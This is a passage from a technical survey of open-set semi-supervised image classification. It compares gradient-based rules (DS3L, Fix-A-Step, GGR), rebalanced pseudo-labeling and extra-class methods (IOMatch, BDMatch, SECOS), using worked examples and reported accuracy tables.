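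$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_s}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\,\langle g_s, g_i\rangle$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient of the labeled loss and $g_i$ the gradient from image $i$. A weight rises if the two gradients point in similar directions and falls if they oppose each other. If they are at right angles, the weight stays where it is.

A real gradient has millions of components, but two are enough for an illustration. Suppose the labeled gradient is $g_s = (2, 1)$. A horse labeled "horse" might contribute $(1, 1)$, whose inner product with $g_s$ is 3, so its weight rises. A horse labeled "deer" might contribute $(-2, 1)$, with an inner product of −3, so its weight falls. An airplane labeled "bird" might contribute $(-1, 2)$, with an inner product of 0, so DS3L leaves its weight unchanged.

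In the original DS3L experiments, which used six CIFAR-10 animal classes with 400 labels each, several standard methods did worse than a baseline trained only on the labeled data when 40% of the unlabeled pool came from unseen classes. DS3L still beat the baseline when that share exceeded 60%. Its weights also separated seen from unseen classes better than softmax confidence did, with an AUROC of 89.5% against 85.0% when the share was 60%. DS3L's extra passes through the network roughly triple the training time.

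### What "never worse" covers

Guo, Zhang and colleagues state that DS3L is, in theory, never worse than learning from the labeled data alone. Their theorem shows that DS3L's average loss on the labeled training images is no higher than the supervised model's.

The theorem defines the supervised model as the one with the lowest possible loss on the labeled images. No model can have a lower loss, so the inequality can hold only as an equality, which DS3L can reach by giving every unlabeled image a weight of zero. A large network can also fit a few hundred labeled images almost perfectly while classifying every airplane as a bird. Its training loss would be nearly the same as the supervised model's, so the theorem guarantees very little about accuracy on new images.

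A further theorem does address new data. It bounds the gap between the weights DS3L learns and the best possible weights by a margin that shrinks with the number of labels:

$$\frac{3\lambda + \sqrt{4d\ln n + 8\ln(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of weight parameters, $\lambda$ measures how sharply the loss changes with them, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. With 100 weight parameters, the 2,400 labels of the CIFAR-10 experiment and 95% probability, the margin is more than 1.1. A model that guesses evenly among six classes has a cross-entropy of 1.79, so the bound allows a large loss of accuracy.

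Han and colleagues reran DS3L with pseudo-labeling as its base method. When all the unlabeled data came from unseen classes, DS3L was less accurate than the labeled-only baseline on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On CIFAR-100 it reached 59.56%, slightly above the baseline's 58.68%, while ordinary pseudo-labeling reached 57.62%. But when the unlabeled data had no unseen classes, DS3L was a point behind pseudo-labeling. Han and colleagues could not finish the runs on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet100 in a reasonable time.

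Han and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the form of the loss. DS3L reduces a vehicle's weight, but any remaining weight still trains the model to call the vehicle an animal. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the weights don't go to zero. A possible reason is that, by the chain rule above, hardly anything pushes a vehicle's weight down if its gradient is nearly at right angles to the labeled one. This is an inference, since Han and colleagues don't report the weights.

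Batch normalization may add to the problem. Zhao and colleagues found that unseen-class images can harm the model through this layer, and an image with a weight of zero still affects the batch statistics if it is processed in the same batch as the others. *Fix-A-Step* reports a less favorable result for DS3L. With half the pool from unseen classes and 400 labels per class, DS3L reached 74.7%, below ordinary pseudo-labeling at 75.4%.

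### Cutting every class to the size of the smallest

Han and colleagues found that pseudo-labels on images from unseen classes concentrate on a few seen classes, and they designed rebalanced pseudo-labeling to counter this. They first train on the labeled images, then select pseudo-labels by a rule that they reapply every two epochs.

1. For each seen class, count the unlabeled images whose probability for that class exceeds $\tau$.
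2. Let $N$ be the smallest of these counts.
3. For every class, keep only the $N$ images with the highest probability for it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model confidently labels 700 images "bird", of which 100 are birds and 600 are airplanes. It also correctly labels 80 images "cat" and 100 each "deer", "dog", "frog" and "horse". The smallest count is 80, so the rule keeps 80 images per class, or 480 in total. At most 80 of these labels are wrong, compared with 600 out of 1,180 before. The rule also discards at least 100 correct labels, at least 20 from each of the five larger classes.

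Fewer false labels remain if the model gives the birds higher probabilities than the airplanes, which it usually does at the start. Fan and colleagues found that this order can reverse after FixMatch has trained on vehicles for a while. The 80 images with the highest bird probabilities would then mostly be airplanes, so the rule needs to take effect early in training.

When one class gets no confident labels, $N$ is zero and the model trains on the labeled images alone. Methods that instead multiply the loss of rare classes have to divide by zero in this case, which may be why Han and colleagues saw their reweighted version diverge on the all-vehicle pool.

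The table gives accuracy on the six animal classes in percent, averaged over five runs. The labeled-only baseline is 76.21.

| Unseen-class share of the pool | Pseudo-labeling | With rebalancing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.23 | 78.76 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 76.50 | 76.92 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 75.85 | 76.80 | 0.95 |
| 75% | 74.60 | 75.48 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 73.97 | 75.38 | 1.41 |

Rebalancing helped at every share of unseen classes, and most when they dominated the unlabeled data. Performance still declined as that share grew, but less steeply. Ordinary pseudo-labeling was already below the baseline at 50%, and the rebalanced version was below it at 75%.

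Han and colleagues also report that, under rebalancing, the proportion of vehicles with an animal label quickly dropped to zero. If that also happened in the all-vehicle pool, the remaining loss of 0.83 points is puzzling, since a model trained without false labels should perform about as well as the baseline. The false labels from the first rounds may have had a lasting effect.

### Fix-A-Step

A method can also ignore where a label came from and examine the update it causes. *Fix-A-Step* computes two gradients at every step, $g^L$ from the labeled batch and $g^U$ from the unlabeled batch, and updates the weights $w$ by

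$$w \leftarrow \begin{cases} w - \epsilon\,(g^L + \lambda g^U) & \text{if } \langle g^L, g^U\rangle > 0 \\ w - \epsilon\, g^L & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size. The unlabeled gradient counts only if it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the labeled one. Either way, the combined step points downhill for the loss on the current labeled batch, because its inner product with $-g^L$ is at least $\lVert g^L\rVert^2$.

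The full method also uses mixup to blend labeled images with unlabeled ones, with soft pseudo-labels for the unlabeled part, and includes all the unseen-class images. The researchers ran each part separately on the animal task, with 400 labels per class and a pool of only vehicles. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Base method | Unchanged | Gradient rule only | Blending only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
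| Π-Model | 73.90 | 74.50 | 77.25 | 79.18 |
| Mean Teacher | 73.75 | 74.33 | 78.38 | 79.23 |
| VAT | 73.87 | 75.35 | 77.87 | 78.52 |
| Pseudo-labeling | 75.45 | 75.92 | 77.88 | 78.72 |
| FixMatch | 78.45 | 79.73 | 81.53 | 82.73 |

The gradient rule added 0.5 to 1.5 points and blending added 2.4 to 4.6, so most of the benefit came from more varied labeled images rather than from controlling the unlabeled gradient. At other unseen-class shares, the rule's effect was often a few tenths of a point, and in two cases it was slightly negative. The main comparison of methods used a single split of the data, so differences that small mean little. The complete method's gain held up in repeated runs with FixMatch and Mean Teacher on five splits.

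The Fix-A-Step paper also argues that filtering is the wrong approach, because Fix-A-Step did better than the same base methods trained on a pool from which every vehicle had been removed by hand. This comparison puts filtering at a disadvantage. When unseen classes make up 75% of the benchmark's pool, it consists of airplanes, cars, ships and horses. A perfect filter leaves only horses, so the model sees unlabeled examples of just one of the six animal classes. The paper mentions this kind of imbalance as a possible cause of the result.

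A more realistic test used heart ultrasound images. The model had to learn to recognize four standard views from 56 labeled patient studies and 353,500 unsorted, unlabeled images, which should include other views. Across three splits, VAT with Fix-A-Step averaged 95.5% balanced accuracy (the mean of the per-class accuracies). OpenMatch, the detector-based method, averaged 94.1% and took two to four times as long to train. The accuracy gap is modest, but few other tests use unlabeled data that weren't assembled for the experiment.

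### Geometric Gradient Rectification

Fix-A-Step either keeps the whole unlabeled gradient or throws it away. In 2026, Chen, Shao and colleagues proposed Geometric Gradient Rectification (GGR), which removes only the part that opposes the labeled gradient $g_s$:

$$\tilde g_u = \begin{cases} g_u - \dfrac{\langle g_u, g_s\rangle}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\, g_s & \text{if } \langle g_u, g_s\rangle < 0 \\[2mm] g_u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

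The model then takes a step along $g_s + \lambda_u \tilde g_u$. Among all vectors that don't oppose $g_s$, $\tilde g_u$ is the one closest to the original $g_u$.

For the horse labeled "deer", with $g_s = (2,1)$ and $g_u = (-2,1)$, the inner product is −3 and $\lVert g_s\rVert^2$ is 5. The corrected gradient is $(-2,1) + 0.6\,(2,1) = (-0.8, 1.6)$, which is perpendicular to $g_s$. Without the correction, the two gradients sum to $(0,2)$, and the step makes 40% of the progress on the labeled loss that $g_s$ alone would make. With the correction, they sum to $(1.2, 2.6)$, and the step makes the same progress as $g_s$ alone. The table shows what the two methods would pass on if each image were the whole unlabeled batch.

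| Image | Its gradient | Inner product with $(2,1)$ | Fix-A-Step uses | GGR uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse labeled "horse" | $(1, 1)$ | 3 | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| Horse labeled "deer" | $(-2, 1)$ | −3 | nothing | $(-0.8, 1.6)$ |
| Airplane labeled "bird" | $(-1, 2)$ | 0 | nothing | $(-1, 2)$ |

Fix-A-Step drops the airplane's update only because its inner product with $g_s$ is exactly zero. If the update pointed even slightly toward $g_s$, Fix-A-Step would apply all of it. When the true angle is close to 90 degrees, noise determines the sign of the product, so Fix-A-Step would discard about half of such updates roughly at random.

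Chen, Shao and colleagues added GGR to three existing methods. The table gives seen-class accuracy in percent without and with GGR, as the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

| Base method | CIFAR-10, 5 labels per class | CIFAR-10, 25 labels per class | CIFAR-100 (50 seen classes), 5 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMatch | 47.26 ± 1.20 / 47.38 ± 1.37 | 64.73 ± 1.78 / 65.23 ± 1.88 | 44.55 ± 1.56 / 45.11 ± 0.73 |
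| IOMatch | 89.87 ± 1.26 / 91.87 ± 1.44 | 93.61 ± 0.29 / 93.64 ± 0.49 | 59.49 ± 0.99 / 60.61 ± 0.89 |
| DAC | 86.69 ± 3.74 / 87.63 ± 2.71 | 93.02 ± 1.23 / 93.25 ± 0.79 | 56.94 ± 0.77 / 57.19 ± 0.25 |

The largest gain on the CIFAR datasets was 2.0 points, and the average over all 27 comparisons was 0.6. Most individual gains are smaller than the variation between runs, but all 27 are positive, which would be unlikely by chance, so GGR probably helps a little. It didn't fix OpenMatch, whose main problem with few labels is that it rejects too many useful images.

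A control experiment suggests that correcting the gradient works better than dropping it. Discarding the unlabeled gradient whenever it conflicts, which is essentially Fix-A-Step's rule, lowered seen-class accuracy in five of eight settings, while GGR raised it in all eight. The sizes of these changes are less certain because the control results have no standard deviations, and DAC alone reached 89.96% on CIFAR-10 with five labels per class in this experiment, about three points more than in the main results.

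### Errors that hide in a batch

Both gradient rules test the whole unlabeled batch at once. If the batch consists of the three images in the example, their gradients add up to $(-2, 4)$, whose inner product with $(2,1)$ is zero. GGR leaves the sum unchanged because the correctly labeled horse offsets the other horse, whose gradient strongly opposes the labeled gradient. With another correctly labeled horse, the sum would be $(-1, 5)$, and Fix-A-Step would also accept the whole batch. In a pool with many seen-class images, most wrong labels are in batches that pass these tests.

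Testing each image separately would avoid this. *Robust Semi-supervised Learning by Wisely Leveraging Open-set Data* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does so with WiseOpen, which keeps an unlabeled image only if its gradient is close enough to the average gradient of the labeled images. Computing a gradient for every image each epoch raised OpenMatch's training time on CIFAR-100 from 11 to 43 hours. Selecting images only every tenth epoch cut this to under 14 hours.

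The accuracy gains were small, with average changes of −0.17 to +0.94 points for FixMatch and +0.30 to +1.94 for OpenMatch. WiseOpen may not select strictly enough to make a large difference. One version discards a fixed number of images. With 100 labels per class on CIFAR-10, it discarded 2,455 of 49,100 images for both FixMatch and OpenMatch, although 20,000 came from unseen classes. The distance also depends on the length of the gradient. An airplane that the model confidently classifies as a bird has a short gradient, so WiseOpen may well keep it.

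### Small pushes in the same direction

Chen, Shao and colleagues found that mislabeled seen-class samples often opposed the supervised direction, while unseen-class samples were mostly at right angles to it. GGR is based on this measurement, which they show in a density plot without giving numbers.

If the measurement is right, GGR barely changes the gradients from unseen classes. The correction multiplies a gradient's length by $\sqrt{1-\cos^2}$, where $\cos$ is the cosine of its angle to $g_s$, so at a cosine of −0.1 the gradient keeps 99.5% of its length. Any benefit must then come mainly from GGR's effect on the mislabeled horses.

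Their theoretical analysis treats the component perpendicular to the labeled gradient as zero-mean noise. But the pile-up that Han and colleagues observed is evidence that these components share a direction, so even small pushes add up. The analysis also measures progress only along the labeled gradient, so it leaves out any steady sideways drift.

Gradients can be at right angles to the labeled gradient and still point the same way as each other. This can happen in the bias terms of the last layer. Suppose a labeled batch has ten images of each of the six animals, and the model gives every image 0.70 for its true class and 0.06 for each of the others. The ten birds push the "bird" bias up by $10 \times 0.30 = 3$, and the other 50 animals push it down by $50 \times 0.06 = 3$. The labeled gradient on this bias is therefore zero, as it is for the other five. A hundred airplanes labeled "bird",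 also given 0.70 for "bird", all push that bias up, by 30 in total. The inner product of their gradient with the labeled gradient is still zero, so neither the labeled images nor GGR counteracts the push.

Resistance comes only once the bias has moved. After it has risen by 0.5, the model gives the labeled birds 0.79 and gives each of the other animals about 0.095 for "bird". The labeled images now push the bias down by 2.7 in total. FixMatch averages the labeled loss over the 60 labeled images and divides the unlabeled loss by 448, so the two sides push with about 0.045 and 0.046. The drift stops there, with every image scored a little too high for "bird". (The example ignores the other unlabeled images, and its numbers are invented.)

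At that point the gradients do conflict, and GGR would remove the airplanes' push, so the labeled images could bring the bias back. But GGR would have to act on the last layer, and by default Chen, Shao and colleagues apply it only to the backbone, which computes the features. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with five labels per class, correcting only the output layers raised DAC to 90.38%, compared with 87.63% for the backbone. For IOMatch, correcting the backbone worked better, and correcting all the layers left it slightly below plain IOMatch. He, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Not All Parameters Should be Treated Equally*, also argue for controlling parameters instead of samples, because only some parameters are essential.

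Some drift may never meet resistance. *Let the Void Be Void* (2025) derives how the loss moves an image's feature vector $f$. With $w_j$ as the last-layer weights of class $j$, $\alpha_j$ as its predicted probability and $k$ as the label, the gradient is

$$\nabla_f \mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} (\alpha_j - \delta_{jk})\, w_j$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 otherwise. Training moves the features of every airplane labeled "bird" toward $w_{\text{bird}}$ and away from the weights of the other classes. The paper finds that the consistency loss generally also makes the feature vector longer, which tends to make the prediction more confident. If the airplanes rely on features that no labeled animal has, the labeled loss doesn't react at all.

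That kind of drift should reduce accuracy only slightly on animals that look like the labeled ones. It would still make the model more confident that airplanes are birds, and it could mislead the model about unusual animals that share features with airplanes. There is little evidence on how far the drift goes. Chen, Fu and colleagues found almost no alignment between the two gradients in FixMatch's last layer, which they call weak coupling, but this doesn't show whether the unlabeled gradients point in similar directions from one step to the next. Nobody seems to have measured that directly.

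### A guarantee for one step

Chen, Shao and colleagues prove that a GGR step lowers the labeled loss if the step size $\eta$ is small enough:

$$\eta \le \frac{\langle g_s, v\rangle}{L\,\lVert v\rVert^2}, \qquad v = g_s + \lambda_u \tilde g_u$$

Here $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of the labeled loss can change. The proof assumes that all parameters outside the corrected part of the network stay fixed.

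The condition gets stricter as the unlabeled gradient grows. Suppose $\lambda_u \tilde g_u$ is at right angles to $g_s$ and ten times as long. Then $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is 101 times $\lVert g_s\rVert^2$, and the largest permitted step is 1/101 of what it would be without unlabeled data. Such a large difference in length is likely late in training, when the model has fitted its few labeled images and $g_s$ is close to zero. If $g_s = 0$, GGR passes the unlabeled gradient unchanged, because no gradient can conflict with a zero gradient.

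The guarantee also covers only the current labeled batch. *Fix-A-Step* notes the same limit for its rule. A step in a direction that reduces the loss on one batch may increase it on the whole labeled set, and too large a step can increase it even on that batch. With only 30 labels, the batch may include every labeled image, but 30 images are a poor sample of six kinds of animal.

If the labeled batch is a poor sample, GGR can fail to correct a harmful gradient. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the gradient over all possible animals is $(2,1)$, but the labeled batch happens to give $(1,2)$. The horse labeled "deer" contributes $(-2,1)$, whose inner product with the batch gradient is zero. GGR therefore leaves it unchanged, even though its inner product with the gradient over all possible animals is $-3$.

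Chen, Shao and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy labeled gradient can make the correction unstable, and they also tried a smoother reference built from several recent labeled gradients. One version removes the part of the unlabeled gradient that lies in the space these gradients span, and another removes only the components that oppose them. DAC alone reached 56.06%, adding plain GGR raised this to 56.90%, and the smoothed versions reached between 56.60% and 57.38%. The best smoothed version took 44% more time per step than DAC alone.

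## Giving unseen-class samples targets of their own

Filters and gradient rules don't correct false labels and differ only in how much they let those labels change the weights. The classifier still labels an airplane in the unlabeled pool "bird." Other methods replace that label with a target that is correct for airplanes. Han and colleagues found that using the true labels of the unseen classes raised accuracy on the seen classes on all five of their datasets. Those labels aren't available in practice, so each method needs a substitute.

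### Learning from features alone

The most cautious target contains no class at all. Wallin, Svensson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning with Self-Supervision*, propose SeFOSS, which trains the network to compute similar features for two altered copies of one image. Let $f_b$ be the feature vector of the weakly altered copy, $f'_b$ that of the strongly altered copy, and $P$ a matrix that the network learns along the way. The loss is

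$$\ell_f = -\frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B}\frac{Pf'_b\cdot f_b}{\lVert Pf'_b\rVert\,\lVert f_b\rVert}$$

Each term is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Training holds $f_b$ fixed, so the target for a distorted airplane is the vector for the same airplane without the distortion. That target is correct whatever the image shows. The loss also needs no confidence threshold, so every image contributes to training from the first step.

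SeFOSS still gives class pseudo-labels to some images, and it chooses them by their energy score, computed from the class scores $z_k$:

$$E = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Softmax gives the same probabilities for an image with scores of 4, 1 and 0 as for one with scores of −6, −9 and −10. Their energies are −4.07 and 5.93, and lower energy indicates a better fit to the seen classes. SeFOSS trains for 50,000 steps with only the labeled loss and the feature loss, then sets its cutoffs from the energies of the labeled images. After that, it assigns pseudo-labels to unlabeled images with clearly low energy and adds a loss that raises the energy of those with clearly high energy. For the images in between, it continues to use only the feature loss.

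The ablation suggests that most of the method's components are optional. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and CIFAR-100 images in the pool, the feature loss alone gave 93.87% accuracy on the seen classes and an AUROC of 0.90 for telling seen from unseen classes. The full method gave 93.73% and 0.92. The energy score also mattered little, since plain softmax confidence on the same network reached 0.89. FixMatch reached only 0.69 in this setting with the energy score, so what a network has trained on seems to matter much more than which score is used.

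SeFOSS doesn't improve seen-class accuracy. FixMatch was slightly more accurate with 4,000 labels (94.07%) and with 1,000 (92.70% against 91.49% for SeFOSS). Wallin and colleagues conclude that ordinary semi-supervised methods match or beat the specialized ones when seen-class accuracy is the only goal. They did not test very small label sets, where the other designs gain the most.

### One extra class

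IOMatch adds a single "unknown" class. Li and colleagues build its target from two classifiers. One is an ordinary softmax over the $K$ seen classes, with probabilities $p_k$. The other is a set of one-vs-all classifiers like OpenMatch's, where $o_k$ is the probability that the image belongs to class $k$ when that class is judged by itself. The target has $K+1$ entries:

$$\tilde q_k = p_k\,o_k \quad (k \le K), \qquad \tilde q_{K+1} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j\,(1-o_j)$$

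The entries sum to one because the formula splits each $p_k$ into a part that stays with class $k$ and a part that goes to "unknown". If an airplane has a softmax probability of 0.967 for "bird", the bird classifier accepts it with probability 0.3, and each of the other five classifiers accepts it with probability 0.05, then the target is about 0.29 for "bird" and 0.71 for "unknown". OpenMatch would leave this airplane out of FixMatch's training.

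IOMatch trains a third classifier, with $K+1$ outputs, to predict this target from the strongly altered copy if the target's largest entry exceeds 0.5. It trains the softmax classifier much as FixMatch does, but only on images whose "unknown" entry is below 0.5. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, IOMatch also rebalances $p$ with a running average of the predictions. Li and colleagues left out this step on CIFAR-10, where it could lower accuracy, probably because unseen-class images distort the average.

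Having other classifiers produce the target weakens the feedback loop. In FixMatch, a classifier trains on its own prediction, but in IOMatch, the output of the $(K+1)$-way classifier does not affect its own target. If its prediction for a horse image drifts toward "unknown", that drift does not change the target, which comes from the other two classifiers. The one-vs-all classifiers' own loss uses only labeled images, whereas OpenMatch's detector also trains on its own decisions about unlabeled images.

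The separation is only partial. All three classifiers use features from one network, so training any of them changes the input of the others. The softmax classifier also still learns from its own pseudo-labels. IOMatch puts an extra layer between the shared features and the two classifiers that deal with "unknown". Removing that layer lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about 2.2 points with four labels per class and 0.8 points with 25.

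Li and colleagues ran IOMatch on CIFAR-100 with 50 seen classes, once with the unseen-class images in the unlabeled pool and once without them. Comparing the two runs helps show how much of IOMatch's success has to do with unseen classes. The table gives seen-class accuracy in percent.

| Labels per class | Unseen classes in the pool | FixMatch | OpenMatch | IOMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | 43.94 | 37.60 | 56.14 |
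| 4 | no | 45.64 | 39.16 | 55.94 |
| 25 | yes | 68.92 | 66.54 | 69.84 |
| 25 | no | 72.74 | 67.80 | 73.28 |

With four labels, IOMatch is ten points ahead of FixMatch even when the pool holds no unseen classes, so most of its lead must come from something other than its handling of unseen classes. Li and colleagues point to the low threshold of 0.5, which lets the third classifier learn from seen-class images that FixMatch would ignore. With 25 labels, the unseen classes lowered IOMatch's score by 3.4 points and FixMatch's by 3.8, so the extra class hardly reduced the harm.

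Papers disagree on whether one class can represent all unseen classes. *Rethinking Safe Semi-supervised Learning* observed that images of different unseen classes cluster in one region of the feature space. It attributes this to the network detecting no familiar objects in them and relying on colors, edges and corners instead. The paper therefore represents all unseen classes with one average feature vector. *Let the Void Be Void* argues that a catch-all class fits the unseen classes in the pool but generalizes poorly to others. In its tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class, IOMatch, which uses a catch-all class, had slightly higher seen-class accuracy than the paper's own method, SkipAlign (93.2% against 92.0%). But IOMatch's AUROC for detecting unseen classes, averaged over classes from the pool and sources that appear only at test time, was 83.7%, against 94.9% for SkipAlign. The catch-all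 class seems to do little harm to classification but considerable harm to detection.

### Several extra classes

Semantic Exploration Clustering, by Han and colleagues, tries to recover what a single class throws away, such as the difference between airplanes and trucks. It gives the classifier $K'$ extra outputs and applies to images whose highest seen-class probability is below 0.3. For these $M$ images it looks only at the extra outputs. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of extra class $i$ for image $j$, rescaled so that the extra classes sum to one. The method then solves

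$$\min_{Q \ge 0}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{K'}\sum_{j=1}^{M} Q_{ij}\log P_{ij} \qquad \text{with}\quad \sum_j Q_{ij}=\frac{1}{K'},\quad \sum_i Q_{ij}=\frac{1}{M}$$

and labels each image with the extra class where its $Q$ is largest. The second condition gives every image the same weight, and the first makes all extra classes equally large.

For example, suppose there are two extra classes, A and B, and the model gives four vehicles probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for A. Picking the likelier class each time would put all four in A. The equal-size condition requires two of them to go in B, and the assignment that best fits the model's probabilities moves the two it is least certain about. Without this condition, all the vehicles could end up in one extra class, much as they piled up in one animal class in ordinary pseudo-labeling.

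The model still generates these labels, so a bad grouping can also reinforce itself. But putting a truck in the wrong vehicle group doesn't add a false example to any animal class.

Han and colleagues combined the clustering with rebalanced pseudo-labeling, which cuts every seen class down to the size of the smallest. The table shows accuracy on the six animal classes as the share of unseen-class samples in the pool varies. The labeled-only baseline is 76.21%.

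| Rebalancing | Extra classes | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | none | 78.76 | 76.92 | 76.80 | 75.48 | 75.38 |
| yes | 1 | 78.86 | 77.17 | 77.12 | 76.88 | 77.27 |
| no | 4 | 78.11 | 77.43 | 77.46 | 76.38 | 74.18 |
| yes | 4 | 78.98 | 78.93 | 77.78 | 77.90 | 78.50 |

On the all-vehicle pool, four extra classes with rebalancing gained 2.3 points over the baseline. Training with the vehicles' true labels had gained 3.0, so the clusters provided most of the available benefit. Without rebalancing, the same clustering scored two points below the baseline. Clustering applies only to low-confidence images, so vehicles confidently labeled as animals are still used to train the seen classes, and their number keeps growing. The extra classes give the model a correct option for vehicles, but a separate method is needed to keep the false labels out of training.

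Most real pools violate the equal-size assumption. When the largest vehicle class was ten times as frequent as the smallest, the full method still beat ordinary pseudo-labeling by 1.15 to 2.55 points at unseen-class shares from 25% to 75%. Larger class lists were harder. On all-unseen pools, the method gained 2.1 points over the baseline on Tiny ImageNet and 0.8 on CIFAR-100, but lost 0.5 on ImageNet100, where training with true labels gained 7.8. Han and colleagues state only one setting, four extra classes, which may be too few to separate 50 or 100 unseen classes.

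### Separate yes-or-no problems

*Binary Decomposition* (Hang and Zhang, 2024) introduces BDMatch, which replaces the softmax with $K$ independent binary classifiers (bird or not, cat or not, and so on) instead of adding an extra class. For an airplane, the correct output of all six classifiers is "no". Each classifier is trained as in FixMatch, with its prediction on the weak copy as the target for the strong one, and uses an image only if its predicted probability is above 0.99 or below 0.01. At test time the model predicts the most probable class, or "unknown" if no class reaches 0.5.

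This makes it possible to meet one of the conditions that airplanes failed in the theory of Wei, Shen and colleagues, which requires the first classifier to be wrong on less than a third of each class. A softmax classifier over animals is wrong on every airplane, but a "bird or not" classifier can be right on most of them. Consistency training would then tend to spread the correct "no". The bird classifier may still confidently accept some airplanes and reinforce that mistake, but the other five classifiers' answers for those images remain usable.

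The price is imbalance. With 20 seen classes of CIFAR-100, each question has one "yes" for every 19 "no" answers in the labeled set. In the full pool, which also contains the 80 unseen classes, the ratio is 1 to 99. A classifier that always answers "no" would be almost perfect, and self-training would confirm it in that habit. BDMatch keeps a running average $\bar p_c$ of each classifier's "yes" probability and shifts the score before it makes a pseudo-label:

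$$\hat p_c = \sigma\!\left(z_c - 0.5\,\log\frac{\bar p_c}{1-\bar p_c}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. If the average is 0.1, the shift is +1.1, and a bird with a probability of 0.973 rises to 0.991 and enters training. An airplane with the same score would enter too, so the correction adds correct "yes" labels at the risk of adding some false ones. The benefit outweighs the risk. Without any such adjustment, accuracy with four labels per class fell from 58.05% to 52.55% with 20 seen CIFAR-100 classes, and from 53.83% to 43.86% with 80.

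Hang and Zhang also used the true labels to remove all unseen-class images from the pool. Accuracy dropped by 3.3 points with 20 seen classes and by 1.5 with 80, so BDMatch was learning something useful from those images. These are single runs, and repeated runs of the method varied by about 2.4 and 1.4 points, but Fan and colleagues also saw a drop, of 3.4 points, when they removed only the vehicles.

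Each cell in the table gives seen-class accuracy and then open-set accuracy, in percent. Open-set accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on each seen class and on "unknown", all weighted equally. FixMatch has no "unknown" output.

| Setting | FixMatch | OpenMatch | IOMatch | BDMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 seen, 4 labels per class | 81.6 / – | 43.6 / 14.4 | 89.7 / 75.1 | 91.8 / 78.3 |
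| CIFAR-100, 20 seen, 4 labels | 46.3 / – | 37.5 / 8.8 | 53.7 / 45.9 | 57.4 / 50.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 seen, 4 labels | 48.9 / – | 33.7 / 7.0 | 56.3 / 46.4 | 59.4 / 55.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 seen, 25 labels | 68.8 / – | 66.5 / 49.8 | 69.8 / 60.8 | 71.8 / 68.2 |
| ImageNet-30, 20 seen, 1% labeled | 52.5 / – | 56.4 / 21.8 | 69.2 / 57.7 | 75.2 / 65.5 |

Li and colleagues report the accuracy of each run's best checkpoint, both for IOMatch and for the methods they compared it with, so a late decline would not show. Still, with few labels, the gap between IOMatch and FixMatch is larger than the variation between runs in most rows.

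### Telling the unseen classes apart

In open-world semi-supervised learning, the extra outputs must also sort unseen-class samples into groups at test time. Labeled images train the seen-class outputs quickly, while the unseen-class outputs learn only from the model's own predictions. The model can therefore come to consistently label airplanes, an unseen class, as "bird" before any output has learned to recognize them.

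ORCA, one of the first open-world methods, slows learning of the seen classes. In the loss on labeled images, it adds a bonus to the correct class's score in proportion to the model's average uncertainty about the unlabeled images. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one has a score 1 higher than the other. Its probability is 0.73, and the gradient pushing its score up has size 0.27. A bonus of 2 raises the probability to 0.95 and reduces the gradient to 0.05. As the model becomes more certain about the unlabeled images, the bonus shrinks and training returns to normal.

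The evidence on how separate targets affect seen-class accuracy is mixed. He, Dong and colleagues found that ORCA's seen-class accuracy rose as they added unseen-class images. In Han and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, it stayed near the labeled-only baseline until the pool held only unseen classes, when it fell to 44.0%, almost 15 points below the baseline. On ImageNet100, it was below the baseline at every unseen-class share. Han and colleagues attribute these losses to the added task of grouping the unseen classes. He, Dong and colleagues used only 100 labels in total, while Han and colleagues used 100 per class in these tests, so there was also much more seen-class accuracy to lose in the latter.

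*SECOS* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead strengthens the unseen classes. It assumes that the names of all classes in the pool, seen and unseen, are available. CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text, assigns each unlabeled image the name that matches it best. For each unseen class, SECOS trains on the $\phi$ percent of images assigned to it with the highest confidence, alongside the labeled data. A further step adds pseudo-labels batch by batch.

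Without any pseudo-labels, the model reached 90.0% on the seen classes of CIFAR-100 and 14.4% on the unseen ones. With the full method and $\phi = 50$, it reached 87.1% and 82.6%. Liu and colleagues also varied $\phi$ from 10 to 90. A small $\phi$ gives accurate labels but so few of them that the model stays biased toward the seen classes. As $\phi$ grows, the labels get noisier, accuracy on unseen classes rises, accuracy on seen classes slowly falls, and overall accuracy levels off. The best $\phi$ is therefore larger than the one that gives the cleanest labels. At $\phi = 50$, the unseen classes have about as many pseudo-labels as the seen classes have human labels.

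Errors in these labels don't feed back, because the CLIP model that makes them is frozen. Liu and colleagues also tried SECOS without this teacher, so that the model being trained, or a running average of it, produced the labels. Overall accuracy fell by 2.3 points on CIFAR-100, 1.7 on a dataset of flowers and 0.4 on ImageNet100, and rose by 0.1 on one of pets. The feedback loop did little damage in these tests, but the student was a pretrained CLIP model that could already match images with the class names. That matching needs a list of the classes, and a pool scraped from the web rarely comes with a complete one.

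### Seen-class images that end up in "unknown"

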